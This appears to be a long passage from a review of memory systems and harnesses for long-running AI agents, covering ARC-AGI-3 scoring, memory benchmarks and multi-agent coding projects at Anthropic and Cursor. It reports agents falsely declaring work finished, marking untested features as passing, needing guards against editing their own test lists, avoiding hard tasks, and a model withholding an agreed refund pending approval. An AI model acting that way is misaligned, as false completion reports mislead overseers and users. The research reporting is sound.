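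OpenAI objects that no harness is neutral. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning, so a harness that removes it tests the model under conditions users rarely encounter. Both sides have a point, because ARC Prize wanted to compare models under one minimal set of conditions, while OpenAI wanted to know what its model could do in normal use.

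In September 2026, ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses. The "Standard" harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the provider's own features to preserve hidden reasoning between calls and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort.

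| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These are the strongest figures in the dispute because both columns use the same unpublished games and neither harness provides code tools. The score depended heavily on reasoning effort in the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, and every adapter run cost less than its Standard counterpart. In the bottom row, where reasoning effort was set to none, there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still added 61 points. Most of that gain probably came from a fuller history of the game. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so chance may explain why Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning than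 with a little.

Better models also narrowed the gap by scoring higher without the adapter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games this way in July, and Astra scored 62.7% two months later. Astra's notes may be part of the reason. It invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of controls, the state of each mechanism and the exact order of its next moves. A model that writes notes this good loses less when the harness discards its reasoning, though Astra still lost more than a third of its score.

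Comparing scores across the two columns is misleading. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. In the bare harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol. The other 37 points of the gap came from changing the harness.

By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came with the Provider Adapter. These scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer show whether a better memory system would help the strongest models.

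### Memory tools that agents hardly used

Access to memory and code doesn't guarantee a good score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a May 2026 run that ARC Prize did itself with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness. The agent had memory and could execute code, and it scored 5.2% on the public games at a cost of $2,912. Karten's *Continual Harness* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.7.

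Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18% in the official harness, but that was on the semi-private games, so the size of any gain from OpenClaw is unclear. Its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 4.9% on the public games in the official harness. OpenClaw's tools may therefore have helped Opus 4.7, but evidently not much.

By contrast, the older Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on the same public games with PRO-LONG. The missing log can't explain the whole gap. Fox and colleagues found that the log added at most 21 points for any model, so Opus 4.6 must have scored at least 21% without it. Karten suggests that OpenClaw's memory remained mostly text and never became programs the agent could reuse. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only that feature.

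Karten's group ran a more controlled comparison, using Gemini 3.1 Pro in two harnesses. Their own harness, Continual Harness, stores facts and short programs called skills, and a separate model call regularly rereads the history and revises the facts and skills. The other harness, Hermes, also provides memory and skills, along with file access, code and a search of past sessions. Continual Harness scored 20.5% for $774, and Hermes scored 8.25% for $5,674.

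Hermes had the tools to save what it learned, but the agent almost never used them. Of its 18,717 tool calls, 86% ran code and only 0.07%, about 13, saved a skill or a memory. It kept writing the same kinds of program, including route-finders and tools for reading the board, and then losing them. With Continual Harness, by contrast, saved skills produced 62% of the moves.

The agent completed more levels in Hermes than in Continual Harness (70 against 64), but it averaged 15.3 times the human number of moves on them, compared with 1.48 times in Continual Harness. A level scores about 0.4% at the Hermes average and about 46% at the Continual Harness average. The stopping rules exaggerate the gap in moves, because Continual Harness ended a game once a level took more than five times the human number of moves and Hermes did not. The rules affect the score much less, because a level completed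 that slowly earns under 4%.

The Duck, an entry by the research group Tufa Labs, won the June milestone prize in ARC Prize's competition with a small open model that plays by writing Python. According to ARC Prize, it continually deletes its oldest messages and keeps only its instructions and recent history. It can still store what it has worked out, because it holds the game's state as variables in a running Python session. Tufa Labs reported that the model did worse with hand-made tools and better when left to improvise its own. The group went on to win the final ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%.

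## Experiments on multi-session tasks: when remembered facts change what an agent does

Suppose a customer reaches an agreement with a support agent on Monday and asks the agent to honor it on Friday, in a new session that contains none of Monday's text. A memory system can store the agreement, but the customer benefits only if the agent acts on it. Most memory tests check only whether a system can answer questions about the past.

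In the best known of these tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, a system processes a long series of chats and then answers questions about them. Scores are already high. *Beyond Recall* (2026) looked at four commercial memory products with reported scores of 70% to 93% on recall tests, and describes recall as less of a frontier problem than it used to be.

A recall question also reveals what the system should look for, but someone who asks an assistant to plan a spring outing doesn't mention allergies. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) therefore tests separately whether an agent knows a preference and whether it acts on it. In its example, an agent remembers that the user is allergic to pollen but ignores this when it plans the outing.

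Some of the older conversations are also now short enough for a strong model to read whole. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared several ways of answering questions about one LoCoMo conversation. One was Mem0, a commercial system that extracts facts and retrieves the relevant ones. It beat putting the full conversation in the prompt only when the model was GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small. It had no advantage with GPT-6 Luna or Claude Opus 5.5.

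### A refund agreed in one session and paid in another

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark that scores an agent's actions instead of its answers. It covers customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. Sessions, called episodes, come in groups of four to six that involve the same people or systems. In a "plant" episode, the agent learns a fact and is told not to act on it yet. An "update" episode may revise the fact, and in a "probe" episode the agent has to take an action that depends on it. Other episodes require no memory.

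Suppose a customer's new lamp arrives scratched.

1. In the first session, the customer and the agent agree on a partial refund of $18, to be paid later.
2. In the second, the customer asks an unrelated question about returns.
3. In the third, the customer has found another scratch, and they raise the refund to $26.
4. In the fourth, the customer asks for the agreed refund without giving the amount. The agent can look up the order, but the order shows only the price of the lamp.
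5. A program checks whether the agent has paid $26. A polite message about a refund earns nothing.

Mishra and Mishra tested agents with one of six memory setups. With no memory, the agent cannot learn the amount. With full replay, it receives the transcripts of all earlier sessions in order. Embedding retrieval searches past sessions for passages with a similar meaning, so it may return both $18 and $26. A rolling summary, which a model rewrites after every session, should mention only $26, and so should a fact store that overwrites old values. The sixth setup combines the fact store with retrieval, so it can also return the old $18 figure.

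Before each run, a leak check confirms that the amount appears nowhere in the probe's inputs or the starting database. In early trials, some agents paid the refund as soon as the customer agreed to it, so the later probe passed before the agent had done anything in it. The harness now counts a success only if the required change happens during the probe.

The study covers 23,440 episodes and cost $42.57 in model fees. A pilot used GPT-4.1 mini, and a larger grid added GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the pilot, agents without memory failed every task that depended on an earlier session but completed 83% to 100% of the independent ones. On the easy tier, where a probe requires one unchanged fact, memory raised success on dependent tasks to between 55% and 100%.

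Agents without memory score zero by design, because the leak check removes every other route to the answer. A better model would also score zero, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both did when tested without memory in later spot-checks. The differences between kinds of memory are more informative, and they are largest when a fact has changed.

### Old and new values side by side

This table gives success rates on the hard tier, where the agent needs the latest version of a revised fact. The GPT-4.1 mini figures are averages of three runs.

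| Memory | Domain | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | Customer support | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| | IT operations | 95% | 45% | 38% |
| | Personal assistance | 30% | 60% | 37% |
| Rolling summary | Customer support | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| | IT operations | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| | Personal assistance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fact store | Customer support | 100% | 100% | 93% |
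| | IT operations | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| | Personal assistance | 70% | 90% | 90% |

Full replay scored 100% throughout, because the order of the transcripts shows which value came last. Embedding retrieval did badly on at least one test with every model, and its results varied between runs. GPT-4.1 mini scored 45%, 90% and 75% in three runs of the same customer-support test. In the pilot, the hybrid, which added a second source of memory to the fact store, scored lower than the fact store alone in all three domains.

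Retrieval usually found the right value. On the pilot's hard tier, it delivered the latest value in 55 probes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them (55%). Mishra and Mishra count the other 25 as ignored memories, which is a little unfair because the old value was often present too. In the transcripts, agents chose the old value, asked the user, or averaged the two. With only 55 cases from one small model, chance could move the 55% rate by about 13 points either way. The automatic check also missed some cases where the agent had used the value in a different format.

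Agents sometimes failed to use facts even when nothing contradicted them. With full replay, GPT-4.1 mini completed only 60% of customer-support tasks that required several facts at once, although the transcripts contained all of those facts.

The quality of the implementation mattered as much as the type of memory. Mishra and Mishra first made the summaries by cutting text short, and hard-tier scores in the three domains were 0%, 15% and 0%. When a model wrote the summaries, the scores rose to 100%, 70% and 100%. In IT operations, however, replacing the fact store's hand-written extraction rules with a model lowered its score on tasks with several facts from 100% to 40%, because the model missed details the rules had caught. A test of one product is therefore weak evidence about the general approach it uses.

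The three main models are small or old by late 2026 standards, but Sonnet 5 showed the same weakness in a customer-support spot-check, scoring 75% with retrieval and 100% with the summary, the fact store or full replay. Opus 4.8 scored only 75% with full replay, for a different reason. It quoted the revised amount correctly but declined to pay and asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. MERIT scores this as a failure, though it is arguably what a shop would want.

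In the easy customer-support tasks, an episode cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with the fact store and $0.00126 with full replay. Across the domains, the most economical memory produced 2.7 to 3.9 times as much extra success per dollar as replay. These histories are only a few short sessions long, and the replayed text grows with each session, so replay's disadvantage should increase over months of work.

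*MemoryTax* found the reverse on its single conversation, where building Mem0's store cost more than the whole run with full context. The number of times an agent uses a store probably explains much of the difference. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many questions it takes for a prepared store to become cheaper per question than searching the raw text. It took about two questions for one light system and about 32 for an elaborate one.

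### Records that were true when written

Outdated memories can also mislead an agent. When Mishra and Mishra planted outdated records in 30% of customer support cases, the success rate fell by 25 points with the hybrid memory. It fell by 20 points with the fact store, though that drop was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Planted contradictions and irrelevant records did little measurable harm.

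In ordinary use, an agent's memory can mislead it without anyone planting false information. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied an agent that publishes software and remembers which items have passed a security check. Suppose a library passes because it uses a model signed with a valid key. Weeks later, a user mentions that the key has been revoked. The notice doesn't name the library, so the agent's record that the library passed doesn't change, and the agent publishes the library.

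GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because something they depended on had failed. The rate was 55% when the failure was one link away and 71% when it was three or more links away. When the agent relied on memory without checking and the records it retrieved didn't mention the failure, it published 645 of 657 items. Reasoning could not have helped in those cases, because the agent would have seen the same text if nothing had failed. It could only have caught the failure by running the check again, which memory was meant to make unnecessary.

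Even when the retrieved records included the failure, the agent still published in 199 of 318 cases. Showing the whole store to both the model that wrote the records and the agent that read them reduced the rate of unsafe publication from 62% to 25%, so a larger window would solve only part of the problem.

The agent's instructions strongly affected how often it acted unsafely. In the main experiment, the prompt told it to reuse whatever memory had already established. On a simpler version of the test, the unsafe rate was 67% with that instruction, 41% without it, and 90% when the prompt told the agent to trust its memory completely. Two existing memory systems, A-Mem and Graphiti, looked much safer, at about 9%, mainly because the agent rechecked most items and so made little use of its memory.

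Wang and colleagues' remedy, Tether, stores each verdict with the exact versions it relied on. If any of those versions fails or is replaced by a newer one, the harness shows the verdict as unsettled and the agent checks again. Tether reduced unsafe publications to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. The unsafe rate was higher when users mentioned a dependency in a different session from the check, at 9% or 22% depending on the order. The histories are simulated, but fact memory did just as badly in a replay based on real security advisories for the programming language Go. When a user forwarded the advisory and asked for a new check, the agent published 62% of the affected dependents with ordinary fact memory and none with Tether.

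### Memory systems against the plain record

Full replay did well in MERIT partly because the histories were short. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested longer ones, with 2,496 questions about logs that averaged 57,000 tokens and came from agents that had browsed the web, written code or played games. The open model Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% of the questions correctly with the log in its prompt. The best existing memory system reached 46.1%, and Mem0 reached 21.0%. Only the researchers' own system, AMA-Agent, did better than the plain log, at 57.2%.

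To find where the systems lost information, the researchers gave the model exactly the passages it needed from a simulated game, and it answered 46% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 27% after a system called MemoryBank had condensed the same passages. Another system, HippoRAG2, kept more of the content, and accuracy was 37%, but this fell to 21% when the system had to find the passages itself. Many of these systems come from work on conversation, where a summary can safely leave out small talk. An agent's log contains less that can be left out. Accuracy with the plain log also fell considerably on synthetic tasks when the log exceeded 32,000 tokens.

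AMA-Bench tests recall within single runs, not across sessions. But Zhao and colleagues also connected six of the memory methods to an agent and measured whether it completed tasks. The methods that answered more questions also completed more tasks, with correlations of 0.96 in a text adventure and 0.98 in database work. So recall can predict which methods help an agent most when the questions concern the agent's own work, though six methods is a small sample. It predicts the size of the benefit poorly. In the database tasks, AMA-Agent answered more than four times as many questions as Mem0 (57% against 13%) but completed only about 1.7 times as many tasks (26% against 16%).

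Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison of eight memory methods, including a long prompt, and an agent that searches plain text files. The text-file agent had the best average rank across conversation, document search, agent logs and tasks that require action, at 3.67, narrowly ahead of the long prompt at 4.00. Much like the agents with complete logs in the game experiments, it leaves the original records unchanged and searches them when a question arrives, rather than curating notes.

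Whether searching beats reading everything depends on how much there is to read. The text-file agent scored 16.5 points below the long prompt on a LoCoMo conversation of about 26,000 tokens, but 29.5 points above it on a collection of 9,811 passages, which was too large for the model's window. Searching also works badly when an answer must be combined from many places. About 61% of LoCoMo questions required this, and systems that organise information in advance beat the text-file agent on them by 13 to 14 points. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks such as keeping a count or tracking a changing state. Retrieval alone consistently failed, while an agent that maintained its own notes did well.

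Chen and colleagues conclude that, on the tasks that required action, the differences between most methods were within the noise. That holds for household tasks in a text simulator, where the long prompt scored 46.7% and the best memory system 43.3%. But in group travel planning, every alternative beat the long prompt's 12.8%, and the best reached 18.8%, a gap well outside the stated variation of about one point. Although the travel planning scores are all low, the memory systems do seem to have helped.

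The results on the household tasks also suggest that memory failed because the systems stored what happened in particular attempts, when the agent needed general instructions. When the researchers worked out the winning procedures from expert play and put them in the prompt as a single sheet of rules, success rose from 46.7% to 71.7%. The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one might have drawn the lessons itself. The rule sheet left about half of the original failures in place, mostly where the right action depended on details such as which cupboard was open. Training the model on the tasks raised success to 86.7%.

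### Delivering a memory at the right moment

An agent may never search for a fact it has forgotten, so some harnesses deliver memories without a request. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (Zhuang, Liu and Ren, 2026) attaches conditions to stored facts that determine when the agent sees them. For example, a note about running tests before deployment appears when the agent is about to deploy. On simulated tasks in email, messaging and other personal applications, this method scored 41.2%, compared with 29.5% for Mem0 and 36.5% for the best memory built into an existing harness. Adding searches at the relevant moments raised Mem0's score to 35.3%, closing about half the gap with the new method, but made it 82% slower. The study has no run without memory, so it doesn't measure how much memory itself contributed.

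Wu and colleagues, whose second agent watches the work and issues reminders, do have such a baseline. In one of their airline cases, a customer claimed Gold status and asked for compensation. The records listed the customer as a regular member, but the agent working alone paid anyway. With the second agent running, a reminder to rely on the verified record prevented the payment.

Their ablations used 278 customer-service tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the work and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 managing the memory.

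| What Sonnet 4.5 received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No help | 55.0% |
| All stored notes at every step | 58.6% |
| Records retrieved by Mem0 | 60.8% |
| Reminders from Opus, with no stored notes | 60.8% |
| Reminders when Opus judged them useful, with stored notes | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step, with stored notes | 61.5% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise the value of choosing when to speak. Their method leads when the airline, retail and telecom groups count equally, but constant reminders did just as well by the share of all tasks passed. The fourth row is harder to explain by memory, because Opus produced almost the whole gain without any stored notes. Adding the notes gained about one more task out of 278, which supports the earlier suspicion that much of the benefit came from a stronger model's help.

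The notes seemed to help in the airline tasks, where success was 78% with them and 62% without, although there were only 50 such tasks. In the telecom tasks, the version without notes did better. The quality of the model managing the memory also matters. On a separate set of command-line tasks, using an untrained open model to manage memory slightly lowered another agent's average score, from 0.709 to 0.693, while training that model raised the score to 0.734.

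### Stored advice in a card game

In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of different kinds of memory in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that takes hundreds of decisions. Their harness builds a new prompt for each decision and never includes the full transcript. It can add summaries of earlier games, or "skills", which are short strategy guides that appear when they match the situation.

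Gemini 3.1 Pro won three of ten games with the most basic prompt, four with a fuller prompt, and six with skills. Adding summaries of past games left the total at six. The pattern resembles the results on the household tasks, where general advice helped and records of particular attempts did not. But the difference between three and six wins could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.37). People also wrote the skills in one version and the templates for them in the other, so the experiment mostly tests whether good advice helps, rather than whether an agent can learn it from experience.

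Stored advice may also suit one model better than another. The researchers gave the skills and summaries used with Gemini to two other models. Qwen 3.6's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. This is weak evidence, because each condition had only five games and neither model won any. Still, a company that replaces the model in a long-running agent would be wise to test the old memory with the new model.

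The same team ran two public agents that keep adding to a single transcript, and neither won any of its five games. Those agents differed from the team's own in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that long transcripts caused the losses.

### What tasks built to need memory leave out

MERIT makes half of its tasks depend on earlier sessions and ensures that the necessary fact exists nowhere else. A real shop would probably record the agreed refund on the customer's order. If it didn't, the agent could ask the customer, which is annoying but usually works. The jump from zero to nearly 100% shows how much memory can matter when every other source is missing, but not how often that happens.

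A rough calculation shows why the frequency matters so much. Let q be the share of tasks that can't succeed without memory, m the success rate that memory brings to them, and h the amount by which outdated or distracting memories lower success on the rest. The overall change is

Δ = q·m − (1 − q)·h.

With q at 50%, m at 80% and no harm, memory adds 40 points. If only 2% of tasks need it, it adds 1.6 points, and a loss of two points on the other tasks would make the agent worse overall. Two memory systems with the same score on MERIT could therefore have opposite effects in two workplaces. The formula also weights all failures equally, although publishing unsafe software may be far more serious than asking a customer to repeat a number.

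Newer benchmarks come closer to ordinary work. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) follows memory through all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, giving agents each project's issues in roughly historical order and comparing the results with a run without memory. People filed those issues for reasons unrelated to testing memory. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) also draws on real project histories and includes tasks meant to reveal whether memory breaks something that already worked. In its broadest comparison, memory has room to help in 120 of the 150 tasks and might do damage in the other 30. That mixture is useful for finding both effects, but because the researchers chose it, a developer can't use the average score to predict how memory would affect upcoming work.

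## Code repositories as working memory: reports and tests from software projects

Programmers kept records of long projects well before anyone built memory systems for agents, and most now use Git. Git stores a project's files and a history of commits. Each commit records which lines changed, when and by whom, with a short message that ideally explains why.

Suppose an agent starts work on an online shop and finds a line of code that rounds every price down. The line looks like a bug, and nothing in the code explains it. But the commit history shows that someone added it in March with the message "match supplier's invoices", so the agent leaves it alone.

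Git history also lets an agent undo its work. When an agent overwrites a plain notes file, it may destroy the only copy of what was there. With Git, it can go back to any earlier commit, so a failed experiment wastes time but does no lasting damage. Anthropic's prompting guide for its 4.5 models recommends Git both as a log of past work and as a set of checkpoints.

Most repositories also contain tests, which help because written notes can go out of date. An agent's note that the login page works may be true when written but false a week later, like the security verdicts in the previous section. Rerunning the login test checks the current code, although this takes time and covers only what someone thought to test.

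Several agents can also share a repository. Each works on its own copy and "pushes" its commits to a central one. Git normally rejects a push if the central copy contains commits that the agent doesn't have yet, so the agent first has to combine the two versions. This lets agents build on each other's work without exchanging messages.

### One feature per session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long agent project to a software team working in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic found that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, could not build a production-quality web application from a request like "build a clone of claude.ai".

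The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once. It would run out of context halfway through a feature, and in the next session it had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application already worked and declare the job done. Agents also marked features complete after a quick test of the code, although the features failed when someone used them in a browser.

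In Anthropic's design, the first session sets up the project for later ones. It writes a list of features, a progress file and a script that starts the application, and makes a first commit. For the claude.ai clone, the list had over 200 entries, such as opening a new chat, typing a question and seeing an answer. Each entry includes steps for checking the feature and a field that initially marks it as failing. Anthropic calls this first session an "initializer agent", but it differs from later sessions only in its opening prompt.

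A later session then goes roughly like this:

1. The agent checks which folder it is in and reads the progress file and the recent Git history.
2. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that doesn't work yet.
3. It starts the application and checks the basics by opening a chat, sending a message and waiting for a reply. If the last session left something broken, it fixes that first.
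4. It builds the one feature and tries it out in a browser, as a user would.
5. It marks the feature as passing, commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

The feature list makes it harder for an agent to mistake 40 working features for a finished product. Working on one feature at a time also leaves less to clean up when a session ends badly. According to Anthropic, browser testing improved performance dramatically because agents found bugs that weren't obvious from the code. They still missed some. The agent couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that used them tended to have more bugs.

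All this works only if the agent doesn't tamper with the list. Anthropic's engineers stored it as JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. They also told the agent to change only whether each test was marked as passing, and never to delete or edit the tests. But the agent that wrote a feature still decided whether it passed, a weakness that Anthropic addressed in its next design.

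### Winding up early

The November harness needed context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong tendency to wrap up work early as its context window filled. Anthropic's March 2026 follow-up calls this "context anxiety". Opus 4.5 showed little of this tendency, so Anthropic's engineers dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with compaction.

Accounts differ on when this changed. In the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) attribute the habit to Opus 4.5 and say that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's prompting guide, which covers Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, also warns about it. Opus 4.5 may have had a milder form that mattered only in some projects.

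The guide also points to a simpler remedy. The 4.5 models can track how much of their context window remains, but they can't detect that the harness will compact the conversation unless someone tells them. Anthropic therefore advises developers to explain this in the prompt and to ask the agent to save its progress as it nears the limit. Wrapping up is sensible for an agent that expects to be cut off, so some of the "anxiety" may have been a reasonable response to missing information. If so, adding a sentence to the prompt could provide some of the benefit of a reset.

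### Parts that newer models stopped needing

The March harness divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of a few sentences into a full specification, a builder writes the code, and the evaluator described earlier tries out the result. The first version, which used Opus 4.5, worked in "sprints" of one feature each. Before each sprint, the builder and evaluator exchanged files until they agreed on what would count as finished. For one sprint on a game's level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria.

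Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent by asking each to create a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games ignored the keyboard. In the harness's version, the player could move and play, although a wall too high to jump blocked part of a level. The harness also cost over 20 times as much. Prabaker and Wilson put its run at about six hours and $200, so the single agent's run must have cost less than $10.

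This demonstration is striking, but it is a poor comparison of the two systems because they weren't trying to build the same thing. The planner had expanded the request into 16 features. For the same money, Anthropic could also have run the single agent 20 times and kept the best result.

Anthropic's engineers then tried to simplify the harness. They first cut it back radically, but the results got worse and they couldn't tell which parts had mattered. So they began removing one component at a time, an informal ablation. Opus 4.6 came out during this work.

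| | November 2025 design | March 2026, Opus 4.5 | March 2026, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | New session for each feature | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
| Division of work | One feature at a time | One feature per sprint | No sprints |
| Specification | Long feature list from the first session | Written by a planner | Written by a planner |
| Checking | Builder tests its own work | Evaluator after every sprint | Evaluator after the build |
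| Shared state | Files on disk | Files on disk | Files on disk |

Opus 4.6 worked coherently for over two hours without sprints. The planner was still useful because without it, the builder started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator was a waste of money on work the model could already do reliably, but it still caught failures in harder parts. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

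The resets and sprints had compensated for a model that lost track of its task or stopped early, so a better model could plausibly do without them. The files stayed because even a better model keeps nothing from an earlier session. Both the model and the test application changed during these trials, so the results don't show how much each removed part had helped.

A detailed handoff can also do harm. Wilson explains that the November harness sometimes listed hundreds of features at the start, and later sessions had to implement any design mistakes in the list. To avoid this problem, the March planner leaves most technical decisions to the builder.

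### A compiler written by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes a much larger project. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents generated 140 million tokens of output, enough to fill a one-million-token context window 140 times.

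When an agent finished a task, the harness started a new session in a clean environment, with no memory of the previous one. No agent was in charge, and the agents could communicate only through the repository. To claim a task, an agent added a small file named after it, such as "parse_if_statement". If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Carlini told the agents to keep progress files up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches, which the finished code would not have shown a later agent.

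The harness also dealt with early declarations of victory in a blunt way. It ran in an endless loop, so an agent that decided the work was finished only ended its own session, and another took its place. (One agent did stop its loop by accidentally killing the program that ran it.)

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback, not on memory. The test program printed only a few lines, to save context, and wrote the rest to an easy-to-search log. It could also run a small sample of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours running all of them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block commits that broke existing features.

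To divide the work, the agents needed separate tasks as well as a shared repository. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single huge task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random. Each agent then had different files to get working, and so different bugs to fix.

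The result was 100,000 lines of code, or about 50 for each session. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It also has serious gaps, including needing GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its own assembler and linker, which produce the final program file, were still buggy, and it fails on some projects. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

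Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 also reached a limit. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining defects, but new features and repairs often broke something else. The agents had the full history, the progress files and extensive tests, so a lack of memory is unlikely to explain the limit. The compiler had probably become too complicated for the model to change safely.

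### A browser written by hundreds at a time

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran into many of the same problems when it used agents to write a web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that he began with a single Opus 4.5 agent, which lost track of its work and repeatedly claimed success when it was far from finished. He then had agents with equal roles coordinate through one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. They held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

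Carlini's agents used locks without this trouble. One likely reason is that each locked a separate task, while Cursor's agents all waited for the same file. Git also enforced Carlini's locks. The two projects used different models, though, so the file layout may not explain everything.

In Cursor's final design, planners divide the project into tasks and workers carry them out, each on its own copy of the repository. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a note on what it did and any concerns or unexpected findings. Agents also keep a scratchpad, which the harness encourages them to rewrite rather than add to, so that old plans don't pile up. Like Anthropic, Lin removed parts that were no longer useful, including a judge that decided when the work was finished and an agent that all changes had to go through.

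The system ran for a week without human intervention and made about ten million tool calls. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that around 2,000 agents were running at once at its peak. The project reached nearly 30,000 commits and over a million lines of code. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cursor as putting the token use in the "trillions". By the time of Lin's interview, a single group of agents working on page styling had sent 12.9 billion tokens to the models in 46 hours, more than six times the input for Carlini's whole compiler.

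Lin let agents commit code with small errors. When he required every commit to be perfect, one typo could hold up the whole system as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. With some slack, errors appeared and disappeared at a steady rate. But this makes the repository a less reliable guide to the state of the project, since an agent may start from code that another agent is still repairing. Lin suggests a final clean-up pass before any release.

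In the demonstration, the browser loaded usable versions of Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, because an agent had disabled it while other agents worked on it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works". The agents were supposed to write it from scratch, but they also used existing libraries, including one for page layout. Lin blames his instructions, which hadn't specified what the agents could borrow. A later run with explicit rules corrected this.

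At this scale, version control can become a bottleneck. Lin notes that Git uses shared locks, which hardly affect one programmer but slow down hundreds of agents on one machine. Anthropic had a similar problem when the number of code changes it merged each day grew more than tenfold, and it moved to its own version control system within five months.

### Instruction files under controlled tests

Lin's experience suggests that written instructions matter a lot, but controlled tests have found little benefit from the most common kind, the AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file that many repositories now include. The harness gives the agent this file at the start of every session. It typically describes how the project is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow.

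In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested instruction files with four combinations of agent and model. They used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had already written instruction files. Files generated by a model lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while raising costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4% and costs by up to 19%. None of these effects on success was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

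The agents acted on what the files said. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains part of the extra cost. But descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini used extra steps to find and reread the instruction file, although the text was already in its context.

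Khatri (2026) tested newer models on 17 tasks in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without instructions and 56% with the full file, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with it. This is weak evidence of no effect, because most tasks were so easy or so hard that instructions could hardly change the outcome. Khatri estimates that the experiment would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time.

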